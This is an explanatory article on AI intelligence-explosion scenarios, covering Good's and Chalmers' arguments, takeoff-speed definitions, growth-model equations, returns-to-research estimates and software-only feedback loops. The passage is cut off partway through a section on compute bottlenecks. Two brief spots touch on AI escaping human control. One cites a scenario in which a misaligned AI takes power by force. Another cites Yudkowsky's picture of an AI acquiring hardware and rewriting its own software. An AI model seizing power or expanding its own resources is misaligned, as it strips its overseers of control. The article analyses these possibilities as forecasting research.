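# Forms of AI intelligence explosion: how they differ in speed and in what can be observed

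## What is an intelligence explosion, and what forms could it take?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI) that comes from AI's own work on improving AI. The idea dates from the 1960s, long before computers could contribute much to their own design, but by 2026 AI companies were reporting that their models speed up their own research. The idea now covers several ways AI could feed its own improvement: better software on existing chips, the ability to do research that only people could do before, or more chips, more factories and a bigger economy. These routes would run at different speeds, and some would be much easier to see from outside than others.

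### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

The statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good thought people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

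Good also guessed how much more it would cost to build an ultraintelligent machine than one with human-level intelligence. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains the usual way. Good accepted the economic point, but thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build an ordinary mind could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. His argument depends on some assumption of this kind being right.

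The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, broke Good's argument into steps. Suppose humans build a machine more intelligent than themselves, that machine builds a more intelligent one, and so on. If each machine exceeds its maker by at least the ratio by which the first exceeded humans, the series eventually reaches superintelligence, which Chalmers defines as a system as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. This holds only if a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this assumption, which Good never states, the proportionality thesis, and considers it the most crucial one in the argument.

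The thesis can fail even if everything Good stated is true. Chalmers imagines a 10% gain in intelligence that leads to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Each machine is smarter than the one that built it, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%. An explosion requires each improvement to lead to another that is large enough to sustain the growth.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recast this as a question about returns on investment. He borrowed k from nuclear engineering, where it is the number of neutrons that each neutron produces. If k is below one, growth from reinvested intelligence dies out. If k is slightly above one, growth is steady, something like that of the world economy, and if k is far above one, there is an explosion. Economists have since made the objection to Good more specific. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues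 (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that machines that can design better machines may still not produce an explosion if ideas get harder to find or a scarce input becomes a bottleneck.

Chalmers also noticed that the argument requires only a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and doesn't depend on the notion of intelligence. Other capacities, such as scientific ability, then explode only to the extent that they increase along with the self-amplifying one. Cunningham and colleagues build this restriction into their models by distinguishing narrow capabilities, which help an AI system score well on AI research benchmarks, from broad ones, which have value in the rest of the economy.

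### The quantities involved

Good wrote as though intelligence came in amounts. Recent work relies on quantities that somebody can at least try to measure.

The process is a feedback loop in which better algorithms produce more capable models, and those models help find better algorithms. The loop requires computing power, or compute. Developers use training compute to create a model and inference compute to run it, so the amount of inference compute limits how many automated researchers can work at once. Laboratories also use a large part of their compute for experiments. Even a company whose AI did all of its research would have to divide a limited number of chips among these uses.

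Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, so a method that needs half the compute is twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year, based on the compute needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, published by the research organisation Forethought, put its recent growth at about tenfold, or one order of magnitude, a year. About fourfold came from more computing power and threefold from better algorithms. They estimated that three orders of magnitude had produced one jump in capability as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

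Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses "effective compute" more narrowly to mean the research labour that a fixed stock of inference chips can supply, measured in human-researcher equivalents. Estimates of effective compute in the broad sense therefore cannot be used directly in Tadepalli's equations.

Effective compute is an input and does not measure what the resulting models can do. Two measures of capability recur in this literature. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes a time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes with 50% probability. On METR's tasks, which come from software and research, the horizon of the best models doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 and every 131 days from 2023, according to the figures Tadepalli uses. The faster rate is nearly a sevenfold increase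 per year. The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. Cunningham and colleagues use it for calibration but warn that both measures have flaws.

### How much acceleration makes an explosion?

Authors who agree on the mechanism define "intelligence explosion" differently. Davidson and colleagues count any feedback loop in which AI improves AI and progress becomes very fast. They set no threshold and regard an exact speed as "fairly arbitrary".

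Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Chalmers quotes an early piece by Yudkowsky that shows how a quantity could do this on paper. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years of work, and the workers are themselves programs running on the computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Physics forbids the infinity, as Chalmers says, so the strict definition really describes how a set of equations behaves before any limit takes hold. (His example is a "speed explosion", in which minds get faster without necessarily getting cleverer. He treats it as logically independent of Good's.)

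Cunningham and colleagues call the weaker case self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up even though human labour, training compute and every other outside input have stopped growing. Tadepalli defines a software-driven explosion in nearly the same way. In Tadepalli's model, the weaker and stronger cases coincide, because any conditions that make progress accelerate without end also make it reach infinity in finite time.

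Whether a plausible future counts as an intelligence explosion can depend on the definition. Suppose AI takes over all the research at the leading companies, and progress becomes five times as fast and then stays at that pace. Davidson and colleagues would accept this as an explosion, since they say one can occur without any acceleration after the initial speed-up. Under Cunningham and colleagues' definitions, it would be neither an explosion nor a self-sustaining acceleration.

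Full automation of AI research does not guarantee an intelligence explosion, and Cunningham and colleagues criticise those who treat it as sufficient. In Tadepalli's model, it is not necessary either. People always keep some share of the tasks, but an explosion can still occur if that share shrinks fast enough.

The loose meaning is more useful for comparing routes, because a fivefold speed-up would matter a great deal even if progress never accelerated again.

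### The speed of AI and the speed of its effects

"Takeoff" is the usual word for the period in which powerful AI arrives, and its meaning has varied even more. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a survey of the vocabulary, lists about a dozen senses, two of which have shaped most of the argument about speed.

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. A takeoff starts when a system reaches roughly human-level intelligence and ends when its intelligence vastly exceeds that of all humanity combined. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The classes reflect how long governments and other institutions would have to react.

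Davidson and colleagues now think Bostrom's fast takeoff is very unlikely, partly because training a new frontier model takes about three months. They also question when to start timing a takeoff. In March 2025 they wrote that the latest language models were arguably already human-level by the standards of that earlier discussion, yet superintelligence had not followed.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defined takeoff speed by economic growth. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if no such four-year doubling comes first. Tom Davidson's earlier *Takeoff speeds report* uses the ratio of one doubling time to the next, and calls ratios of four or more fast and ratios of two or less slow. Between 1100 and 1913, each doubling of world output took between a half and a third as long as the one before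 it. Since 1913 the ratios have all been below two, and the doubling that ended in 2000 took longer than the one before it.

Christiano uses "slow" to mean smooth. The word has confused many readers, because an economy that doubles in four years is growing faster than the world economy ever has. The essay *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* adds that a smooth takeoff could well take less calendar time than an abrupt one.

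Bostrom and Christiano measure different things, which Davidson's report calls capabilities takeoff speed and impact takeoff speed. Capabilities takeoff speed is how quickly AI systems come to match and surpass human abilities. Impact takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from having a significant effect on the world to transforming it. Davidson mostly measures capabilities takeoff speed by the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by what people earned from them in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. He measures impact takeoff speed by how long annual growth in world output takes to rise from 5% to 20%.

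Fast progress in capability makes a fast impact more likely, but one can be faster than the other. If regulation and safety concerns keep advanced AI out of most workplaces and ease only over decades, capabilities can take off with little effect on the economy at first. Impact can grow faster than capability if more advanced systems spread more quickly than earlier ones did. In Davidson's extreme case, rules stop AI from having almost any economic effect until a misaligned system takes power by force, so the whole impact arrives at once.

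Physical inputs can also limit AI's effect on the economy. In Davidson's growth model, unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if technology and the stock of machines and buildings stay fixed. Dangerous capabilities could therefore exist well before growth figures move. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* describes two extremes. In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has modest effects on the world until a breakthrough sets off a rapid explosion. In a "turbocharged economy", AI drives growth across many sectors as it takes on more ambitious tasks, and society learns by trial and error.

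### One project or the whole economy

Much of this vocabulary comes from an online debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky in late 2008. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to pull far ahead of everyone else. He argued that humans have built on their discoveries for millennia but have never been able to use them to make their brains larger or faster. An AI could do this by rewriting its own software or acquiring more hardware, without having to build chip factories first. He therefore expected its growth to be far steeper than anything in economic history.

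In economist Robin Hanson's model, computers run emulations of human brains and the world economy doubles in a matter of months. But he doubted that one system could outgrow everyone else. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* cites him as saying that the issue is how fast one AI system grows, over a broad range of tasks, relative to the rest of the world. Hanson sees AI as an input to the economy, like electricity. In Yudkowsky's version of this view, which he says Hanson had not confirmed, any one AI would contribute little compared with an economy of seven billion people, so research around the world would still matter more than one machine's work on itself.

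Christiano thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely, but he expects no project to leap suddenly ahead of all the others. Eric Drexler, who pictures future AI as a collection of specialised services, describes self-improvement as a continuum, from one system that improves only itself to an entire world that works on improving it.

A good way to sort the forms of intelligence explosion is by how much of the world is part of the self-improvement loop. Current accounts of a software explosion fall partway along this range. The central example in Davidson and colleagues is a company that has automated all its research and engineering. As in Yudkowsky's account, power is concentrated in a few hands, but here the system that improves itself is an organisation with thousands of AI workers and a large stock of chips.

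### A map of the forms

Intelligence explosions can be classified by what AI improves. Davidson and colleagues identify three loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and training methods. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips, and in the chip production loop, AI and robots build more of them. The researchers call the number three "natural but somewhat arbitrary". They expect the software loop to start first because the work is entirely virtual and each round takes months, while a new chip factory takes years to build. Earlier loops would keep running when later ones began, so each explosion they name includes the earlier loops as well as the newest one. Cunningham and colleagues add a loop in which AI raises economic output, which pays for more compute and data.

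| Form | What AI improves | What stays roughly fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Software-driven | Algorithms, data, training methods | The stock of chips |
| AI-technology | Software and chip designs | The number of chip factories |
| Full-stack | Software, chip designs, and the building of chips and factories | Natural resources |
| Economy-driven | Output in general, which pays for chips, power, robots and data | Natural resources |

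The last two forms overlap. A full-stack explosion already involves mining, construction and energy, and the economy-driven form differs mainly in that any profitable use of AI can contribute to it, even if it is unrelated to chips.

The other division is by what improves when AI gets better. Tadepalli separates efficiency, the research output that a unit of compute yields on tasks AI can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Most growth models combine the two into one quantity of research effort. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If they could not, then more copies of a limited system cannot always replace a system that can do harder tasks.

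The line between efficiency and capability is partly a convention. If a new model writes better code than the last one at the same price, Tadepalli counts the improvement as efficiency, assuming that higher quality and a lower price are interchangeable within a single task. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in a 2025 analysis of software progress, count it as capability. The two sources' figures for "capability growth" are therefore not comparable.

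A capability-driven explosion is driven mainly by AI becoming able to do more, and harder, research tasks. The term is not settled, and it belongs to the second division, so it can overlap with the forms in the table. For example, an explosion can be software-driven, because the chips stay the same, and also capability-driven, because the decisive software gains are the ones that let AI take over work people still do. In Tadepalli's model, a software-driven explosion needs both kinds of improvement to be fast enough. The economy-driven form also depends on AI being able to do a wide range of tasks, since doing a few office tasks more cheaply would not build power stations.

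The forms can follow one another or overlap. In Davidson and colleagues' "bumpy" scenario, a rapid software explosion slows after about three orders of magnitude, and explosions through chips and factories come later and begin somewhat slowly. In their "rapid" scenario, the software explosion runs for six orders of magnitude or more and improves technology enough to shorten the delays in making chips. The later explosions then start before the first has noticeably slowed, so it would be hard to tell from the pace of progress alone where one ended and the next began.

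## When does a feedback loop speed up, and when does it fade?

In Chalmers's example of a failed explosion, each gain in intelligence is half as large as the one before, so the loop fades. Whether a real loop would also fade depends on two opposing effects. Better AI adds to the research effort, but the easiest improvements are made first and later ones take more work. Most recent models of AI progress start from an equation used by economists that includes both effects.

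### The law of motion

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. For AI software it is:

rate of progress = δ · (research input)^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the software's level, such as its algorithmic efficiency, and the rate of progress is how much A rises per unit of time. Research input is the amount of work that goes into improving the software, and δ (delta) is a constant that measures how productive that work is.

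The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they make it only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them repeat each other's work or spend time coordinating. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use 0.6 but know of no good evidence for the value. They apply the penalty only to researchers working in parallel. A researcher who thinks twice as fast gets twice as much done without duplicating anyone's work, so making researchers thirty times faster speeds up progress more than having thirty times as many of them.

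The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to A^(−β). If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate a fixed team can achieve. If β is 0.5, halving it takes two doublings. A fixed team therefore can't sustain even exponential growth. In Jones's original model, technology grows exponentially only because the number of researchers does too. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress in older industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, has also taken ever more research.

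The equation assumes that these exponents stay constant, which has only indirect support. Solar panels, transistors and many other products have become cheaper by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubled. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites this pattern to defend a similar rule for research. It acknowledges that the pattern mostly reflects learning on the production line, and that a different relationship might fit AI better, which could overturn the analysis.

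### What changes when AI does the research

Suppose that AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research input is then proportional to A, and substituting this into the law of motion gives:

rate of progress = constant · A^(1 + λ − β)

The percentage growth rate is now proportional to A^(λ−β), so whether it rises or falls as the software improves depends on which of λ and β is larger. This is usually expressed as the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research. The growth rate rises if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1. If r is exactly 1, the rate stays constant and growth is exponential.

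The same ratio is the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If people do the research and both their effort and the software grow at steady rates, the extra effort must exactly offset the increasing difficulty. This requires software to grow λ/β times as fast as research effort. Researchers can therefore estimate r from past human research, before AI takes over the research, though published estimates fall on both sides of 1.

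*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. Ord also labels this r, so calling it p avoids confusion. p is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, which is also when λ/β is above 1. But the two values can differ. With λ at 1, an r of 2 corresponds to a p of 1.5, and an r of 0.7 to a p of about 0.57.

Ord also notes that this models a labour explosion, in which the amount of AI work that the chips can supply grows. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also do research that makes it more intelligent. Davidson and Houlden include such gains by counting a capability improvement as a doubling of software if it helps research as much as doubling the number of AI copies would. This keeps the equation simple, but the rate for converting capability improvements into doublings is partly a guess.

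### How quickly the doublings shorten or lengthen

A toy model from Forethought illustrates the threshold. At first the chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is efficient enough for the same chips to run two copies. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the second takes six papers, which two copies write in three months, and the third takes 18, which four copies write in four and a half months. Progress fades because the number of papers needed triples with each doubling, while the number of copies only doubles.

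Now suppose each doubling requires only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The second doubling requires three papers and takes a month and a half, and every later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. Ideas still get harder to find, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. If the pattern continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but twice as many AI researchers are available to do it, so it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. This simple version assumes that λ is 1 and that labour is the only input. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the later doubling times are as follows.

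| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First four doublings, in months | Time for infinitely many doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 41 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 | 110 months |
| 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | No limit |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 12, 16, 22, 29 | No limit |

If r is slightly above 1, the loop accelerates gently at first. When r is 1.2, the doubling time falls to 8.5 months after three further doublings, compared with one when r is 2.

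A loop that fades can still be fast for a while. Forethought considers a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes only a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year before progress slows substantially. Whether progress accelerates depends on r, but the amount of progress in the first year also depends heavily on the starting speed.

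Duplicated effort and the need for experiments make progress speed up or slow down more gradually. In Davidson and Houlden's model, research combines labour with compute for experiments, and only the labour grows. They give labour a weight of one half, which multiplies λ wherever it appears, including in r. With their median values and an r of 2, a 12-month doubling is followed by one of 10.8 months instead of 8.5. With an r of 0.7, the next doubling takes 13.1 months instead of 16. The threshold between speeding up and slowing down is still an r of 1.

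r would not stay constant either. Software on a fixed stock of chips must have some best possible level, where r is zero because further research can't help. Davidson and Houlden subtract a constant amount from r at each doubling so that it reaches zero at this ceiling. With their median values, r starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is 44 doublings away, so r falls below 1 after eight doublings. Progress would then begin to slow, with most of the possible improvement still to come. The straight-line decline is a modelling choice, and a different path for r would move the turning point.

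### Adding up several loops

Cunningham and colleagues have a more general rule that also works for loops with many links. They measure the strength of each link by its elasticity, which is the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1%. The exponents in the law of motion are elasticities, so a λ of 0.6 means that 1% more research input raises the rate of progress by about 0.6%.

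The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Suppose that 1% more algorithmic efficiency makes models 2% more capable on some scale, and that 1% more capability speeds up algorithmic progress by 0.2%. The loop's strength is then 2 × 0.2, or 0.4. Because the elasticities multiply, one very weak link can make the whole loop weak even if the others are strong. If better models didn't speed up research at all, the loop's strength would be zero.

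The strengths of parallel loops add. Algorithmic progress also depends directly on the algorithms that already exist, because past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder to find. If the strength of that direct loop is 0.5, the total is 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. Progress accelerates only if the total is above 1, so here it fades. If better models sped up research by 0.3% instead of 0.2%, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate, though neither loop is strong enough to cause this alone.

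The rule gives the same condition as before. In the law of motion, the direct loop has strength 1 − β, and the loop through AI labour has strength λ, because 1% better software supplies 1% more labour. The two strengths add up to 1 + λ − β, which is p.

Simple addition works if algorithmic efficiency is the only thing that accumulates. If AI also funds growing stocks of chips and data, each stock can speed up the growth of the others. The test then uses a matrix of these effects, and progress accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, a measure of how strongly the whole system amplifies itself, is above 1. Loops too weak to accelerate progress on their own can still do so together.

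A total that is above 1 today may later fall below it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model development much more than others, which could produce temporary growth spurts. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's compute to zero, overall efficiency would only double. The loop would look strong at first, then weaken as the other process came to use nearly all the compute. Some algorithms are also close to a natural limit. One that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can improve by only a factor of two.

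### Faster than exponential, but not infinite

If p stays above 1, the law of motion implies that A passes every finite level before some fixed date, where its curve has a vertical asymptote. Mathematicians call this a singularity. Ord takes the asymptote as a sign that something outside the model must intervene before that date, though the curve could still describe much of the rise well.

In models of this kind, all growth that is faster than exponential leads to a singularity. Ord shows that this result depends on the models' assumptions, one of which is that the rate of progress is a power of A. Suppose instead that A is the number of AI researchers, and that each one's contribution is proportional to log A because they benefit slightly from each other's work. The rate of progress is then proportional to A · log A. A eventually outgrows every exponential, but it remains finite at all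 times.

There is a singularity if the times that A needs for each small step upwards add up to a finite total as A goes to infinity. If the total grows without limit, as it does for A · log A, there is none. By itself, this case is mainly of mathematical interest, because few formulas grow faster than exponentially without reaching a singularity, and a small amount of duplicated effort would be enough to push a real process out of this range.

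The second assumption, that the law of motion is continuous, matters much more. It treats every improvement as if it immediately helped to produce the next. Real loops run in steps, because somebody has to design, train and deploy a new model before it can contribute. Ord compares this to the howl of a microphone picking up its own speaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, which are short enough to ignore, whereas the steps in AI development can last months.

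If progress comes in steps with a minimum length, no finite amount of progress per step can produce a singularity, because only a finite number of steps fit before any given date. Suppose the rate of progress equals A², starting from A = 2. In continuous time, A becomes infinite after half a unit of time. In steps one unit long, A goes from 2 to 6, then 42, then 1,806, then 3,263,442, which is far faster than exponential growth, but every value is finite.

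### Why the generation time has to shrink

The time that one trip round the loop takes is its generation time. Ord's theorem gives two conditions for a singularity in a process that moves in steps:

- The generation times must add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradox about completing infinitely many steps in a finite time.
- A must eventually pass every finite level if the loop runs enough times. He calls this the boundlessness condition.

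A grows beyond every level by a fixed date if and only if the generation times have a finite sum and A has no ceiling. If the generation times add up to infinity, the loop can run only a finite number of times before any date. If A has a ceiling, it can't pass that ceiling even if the loop runs infinitely many times. When both conditions hold, infinitely many runs finish by a fixed date, and together they raise A without limit.

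Exceeding one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. Suppose the generation times shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Their sum is infinite, so there is no singularity even if each trip multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth generation time is instead 1/n^1.01, the times shrink only slightly faster, but their sum is finite. A singularity then follows even if the nth trip adds only 1/n to A.

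In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published an example that meets both conditions. As in Yudkowsky's later example of computers that speed up their own improvement, each doubling of speed takes half as long as the last, so the generation times add up to four years. The roboticist Hans Moravec found that speeds need not double each time. Making the nth generation of machines n² times as fast as the first is enough, though n times as fast is too slow. As Ord notes, the real process has needed more and more labour and capital, and practical limits restrict how quickly manufacturers can produce faster chips.

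The doubling time can shrink even if the generation time doesn't. Suppose every new model takes three months, and successive models improve on their predecessors by factors of 2, 4, 16 and 256. The first three months contain one doubling, the next three contain two, then four, then eight. The doubling time heads towards zero, but only four models appear each year and there is no singularity. The finite totals in the table above, such as 41 months for an r of 2, therefore require generation times to shrink as well. With a minimum generation time, the loop could still outpace every exponential, but its level at 41 months would be finite. So observing an accelerating growth rate is not enough to show that a singularity is approaching.

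Forethought argues that training runs could get shorter and shorter, which would let generation times keep shrinking. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a company could train a model in a third of the time and use the remaining factor of ten to make it more powerful. Davidson and Houlden include this trade in a variant of their model, in which training time has to halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles. Each halving uses up one doubling of software. If the pace would otherwise have doubled after five software doublings, it now takes six, so progress still accelerates, but more slowly.

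Ord thinks that each feedback loop probably has a minimum duration, though more research could shorten it considerably. An AI agent can redesign its scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out tasks, in seconds, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Better pretraining, the long first phase of training, takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades. This is compatible with Forethought's argument over a limited range, since a training run could become many times shorter before it reached its minimum duration.

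The meaning of an infinite A also depends on what A measures. If A is a system's average time between mistakes on a given kind of task, an infinite value means only that its accuracy has reached 100%. Software efficiency has a similar limitation. Ord notes that even unlimited effective compute might not make current systems good at tasks where there is no clean way to score the answers.

### From human speed to machine speed

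If generation time has a floor and each trip round the loop improves A by the same percentage, Ord expects an intelligence explosion to pass through four phases:

1. Human researchers do the work, and A grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and generation times fall. The growth rate rises, so progress is faster than exponential.
3. Generation times reach their floor. Growth is exponential again, but at machine speed.
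4. A approaches a ceiling, and growth slows to a plateau.

In this account, the faster-than-exponential phase is a transition between two exponential phases. The minimum time per trip, or floor, determines the growth rate in the second phase. If each trip doubles A and the floor is one month, A grows about 4,000-fold a year once trips reach that floor. Ord notes that even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of human-paced progress into each year.

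The sequence depends on each trip around the loop producing the same percentage gain. If each trip added a fixed amount instead, growth would be linear once the generation time reached its floor. If the percentage gains kept rising, growth could stay faster than exponential even with a fixed generation time.

Under the standard law of motion with constant exponents, ideas getting harder to find can slow progress indefinitely but never stop it, so the final plateau must have another cause. Ord describes several possible ceilings, most of them well below the limits of intelligence itself. Neural networks might fall far short of the best possible algorithms, or silicon chips far short of what physics allows. There might be too little training data for some skills, or the first AI system in the chain might have flaws that its successors cannot overcome. Two explosions that began in different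 places could therefore stop at very different levels.

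## How would an explosion driven by software alone work?

Once AI can do a company's research, whether the software loop accelerates depends on r, the returns to research, and on whether extra thinking can make up for a fixed supply of compute for experiments. There is little evidence on either.

### From assistants to a workforce

AI first takes over research engineering, which is the coding, testing and debugging for experiments. This stage was well advanced by late 2026. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them, although OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days. The next stage is research itself, which includes choosing questions and designing experiments. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's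 Forethought analysis, which introduced the toy model of AI-written papers, begins at the point where AI can do all of this without people.

Training a frontier model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so once a training run ends, the same chips can run a great many copies to do AI research. In March 2025, Eth and Davidson estimated that there would probably be hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. They expected the number to reach many millions within a few years because training runs were growing. By comparison, they thought that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people worldwide did some kind of AI software research, few of them on the most advanced systems.

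But a copy may do much less work than a human researcher. The first AI able to do all the research might need thousands of seconds to do the thinking an expert does in one. If so, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson expect this gap to shrink because better software reduces the compute needed for the same thinking.

Chan and colleagues estimate the workforce from tokens, the fragments of words that language models produce. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If that amounts to one researcher's working day, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. A tenfold error either way would put the number between 2 million and 200 million, while frontier companies employ thousands of researchers. The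 estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's models, and that OpenAI would use all of this capacity for research.

The workforce looks for better algorithms, data and training methods, which the company can use in two ways. It can run a model of the same quality more cheaply, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and so have more researchers on the same chips. Or it can get better researchers by training a more capable model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. Eth and Davidson think the gains in capability matter more, because developers tend to use the most powerful model available.

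Even at the recent pace of software progress, this workforce would grow quickly. Eth and Davidson estimate that efficiency doubles about every six months, both for training language models and for running them. At that rate, a fixed stock of chips could run 100 times as many AI researchers after a little over three years. But the problems they work on would get harder over the same period.

### Estimates of the returns to research

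Which effect is stronger depends on r, which researchers infer from past human work, as in Eth and Davidson's roughest estimate. The median gain in efficiency on large problems was 28% a year across many kinds of computer algorithm. The numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates, used as a proxy for research effort, grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4, though Eth and Davidson warn that the estimate's assumptions are questionable.

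Epoch AI made more careful estimates for individual fields, using the number of researchers in each as the measure of effort. Eth and Davidson list these central values:

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (optimisation under linear constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (efficiency in the use of data) | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (solving logical constraints) | 3.5 |

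Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these to frontier AI. Its plausible range is 0.8 to 2.4, which includes values below 1, at which the loop would fade. In a later analysis cited by Chan and colleagues, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. The 90% intervals are roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last is entirely above 1.

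None of these figures directly describes AI researchers working with a fixed stock of chips, so Eth and Davidson adjust them by judgement. They raise r perhaps twofold because better training methods combine with improvements made after training, and perhaps twofold again because efficiency figures miss many gains in capability, which gives a range of about 1 to 4. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 because a company with fixed compute could not keep running more and larger experiments.

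Davidson and Houlden estimate that r is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The estimate already accounts for experiment compute staying fixed and for AI becoming smarter, so it isn't directly comparable with Epoch's figures. They use a log-uniform distribution over the range, which gives about a 60% chance that r is above 1.

Cunningham and colleagues get a value of about 1 from recent data on AI companies, in which algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and compute for experiments each roughly tripled every year. They also list an estimate that efficiency rises tenfold a year if improvements at every stage of development are counted, which would make the value about 2. Their calculation includes compute in research effort, so a loop in which only AI labour grows would have lower returns.

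### Why the estimates are so uncertain

One difficulty is deciding who counts as a researcher. Ho and Whitfill count the people who published papers in each field. Defining a field too narrowly leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas the field used, and defining it too broadly includes people who contributed nothing. As Chan and colleagues point out, leaving out neighbouring fields distorts r unless research effort there grew at the same rate.

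Existing estimates for AI software are based on the compute needed to train a model, but the number of AI systems that can do research depends on the compute needed to run each one. Nobody knows whether research brings similar returns in both. Chips also became more plentiful throughout the period, so the estimates may attribute to human researchers some progress that came from more compute, which would make r too high. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would make r too low.

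The fitted exponents also look suspicious. From Ho and Whitfill's results, Chan and colleagues calculate an average λ of 1.40 and an average β of 1.01. A λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, but λ is supposed to represent duplicated effort, which would put it below 1. Researchers may help each other more than they get in each other's way, or some of the gains attributed to them may have had another cause.

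Even a well-measured r might not hold during an explosion. Economists have tested these models on growth of a few per cent a year, whereas an explosion could multiply the research workforce many times in a year.

### The objection from experiments

The strongest objection to a software explosion is that AI research needs experiments. Researchers usually test an idea by training a model with it, which takes compute. A company with a fixed number of chips can run a limited number of experiments, however many AI researchers it has. Those researchers could plan each experiment better, but once they can't improve the planning further, progress depends on the number of experiments, and later ideas will probably need more of them.

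Economists describe how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and fixed compute limits what any amount of labour can achieve. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what an explosion requires in each case:

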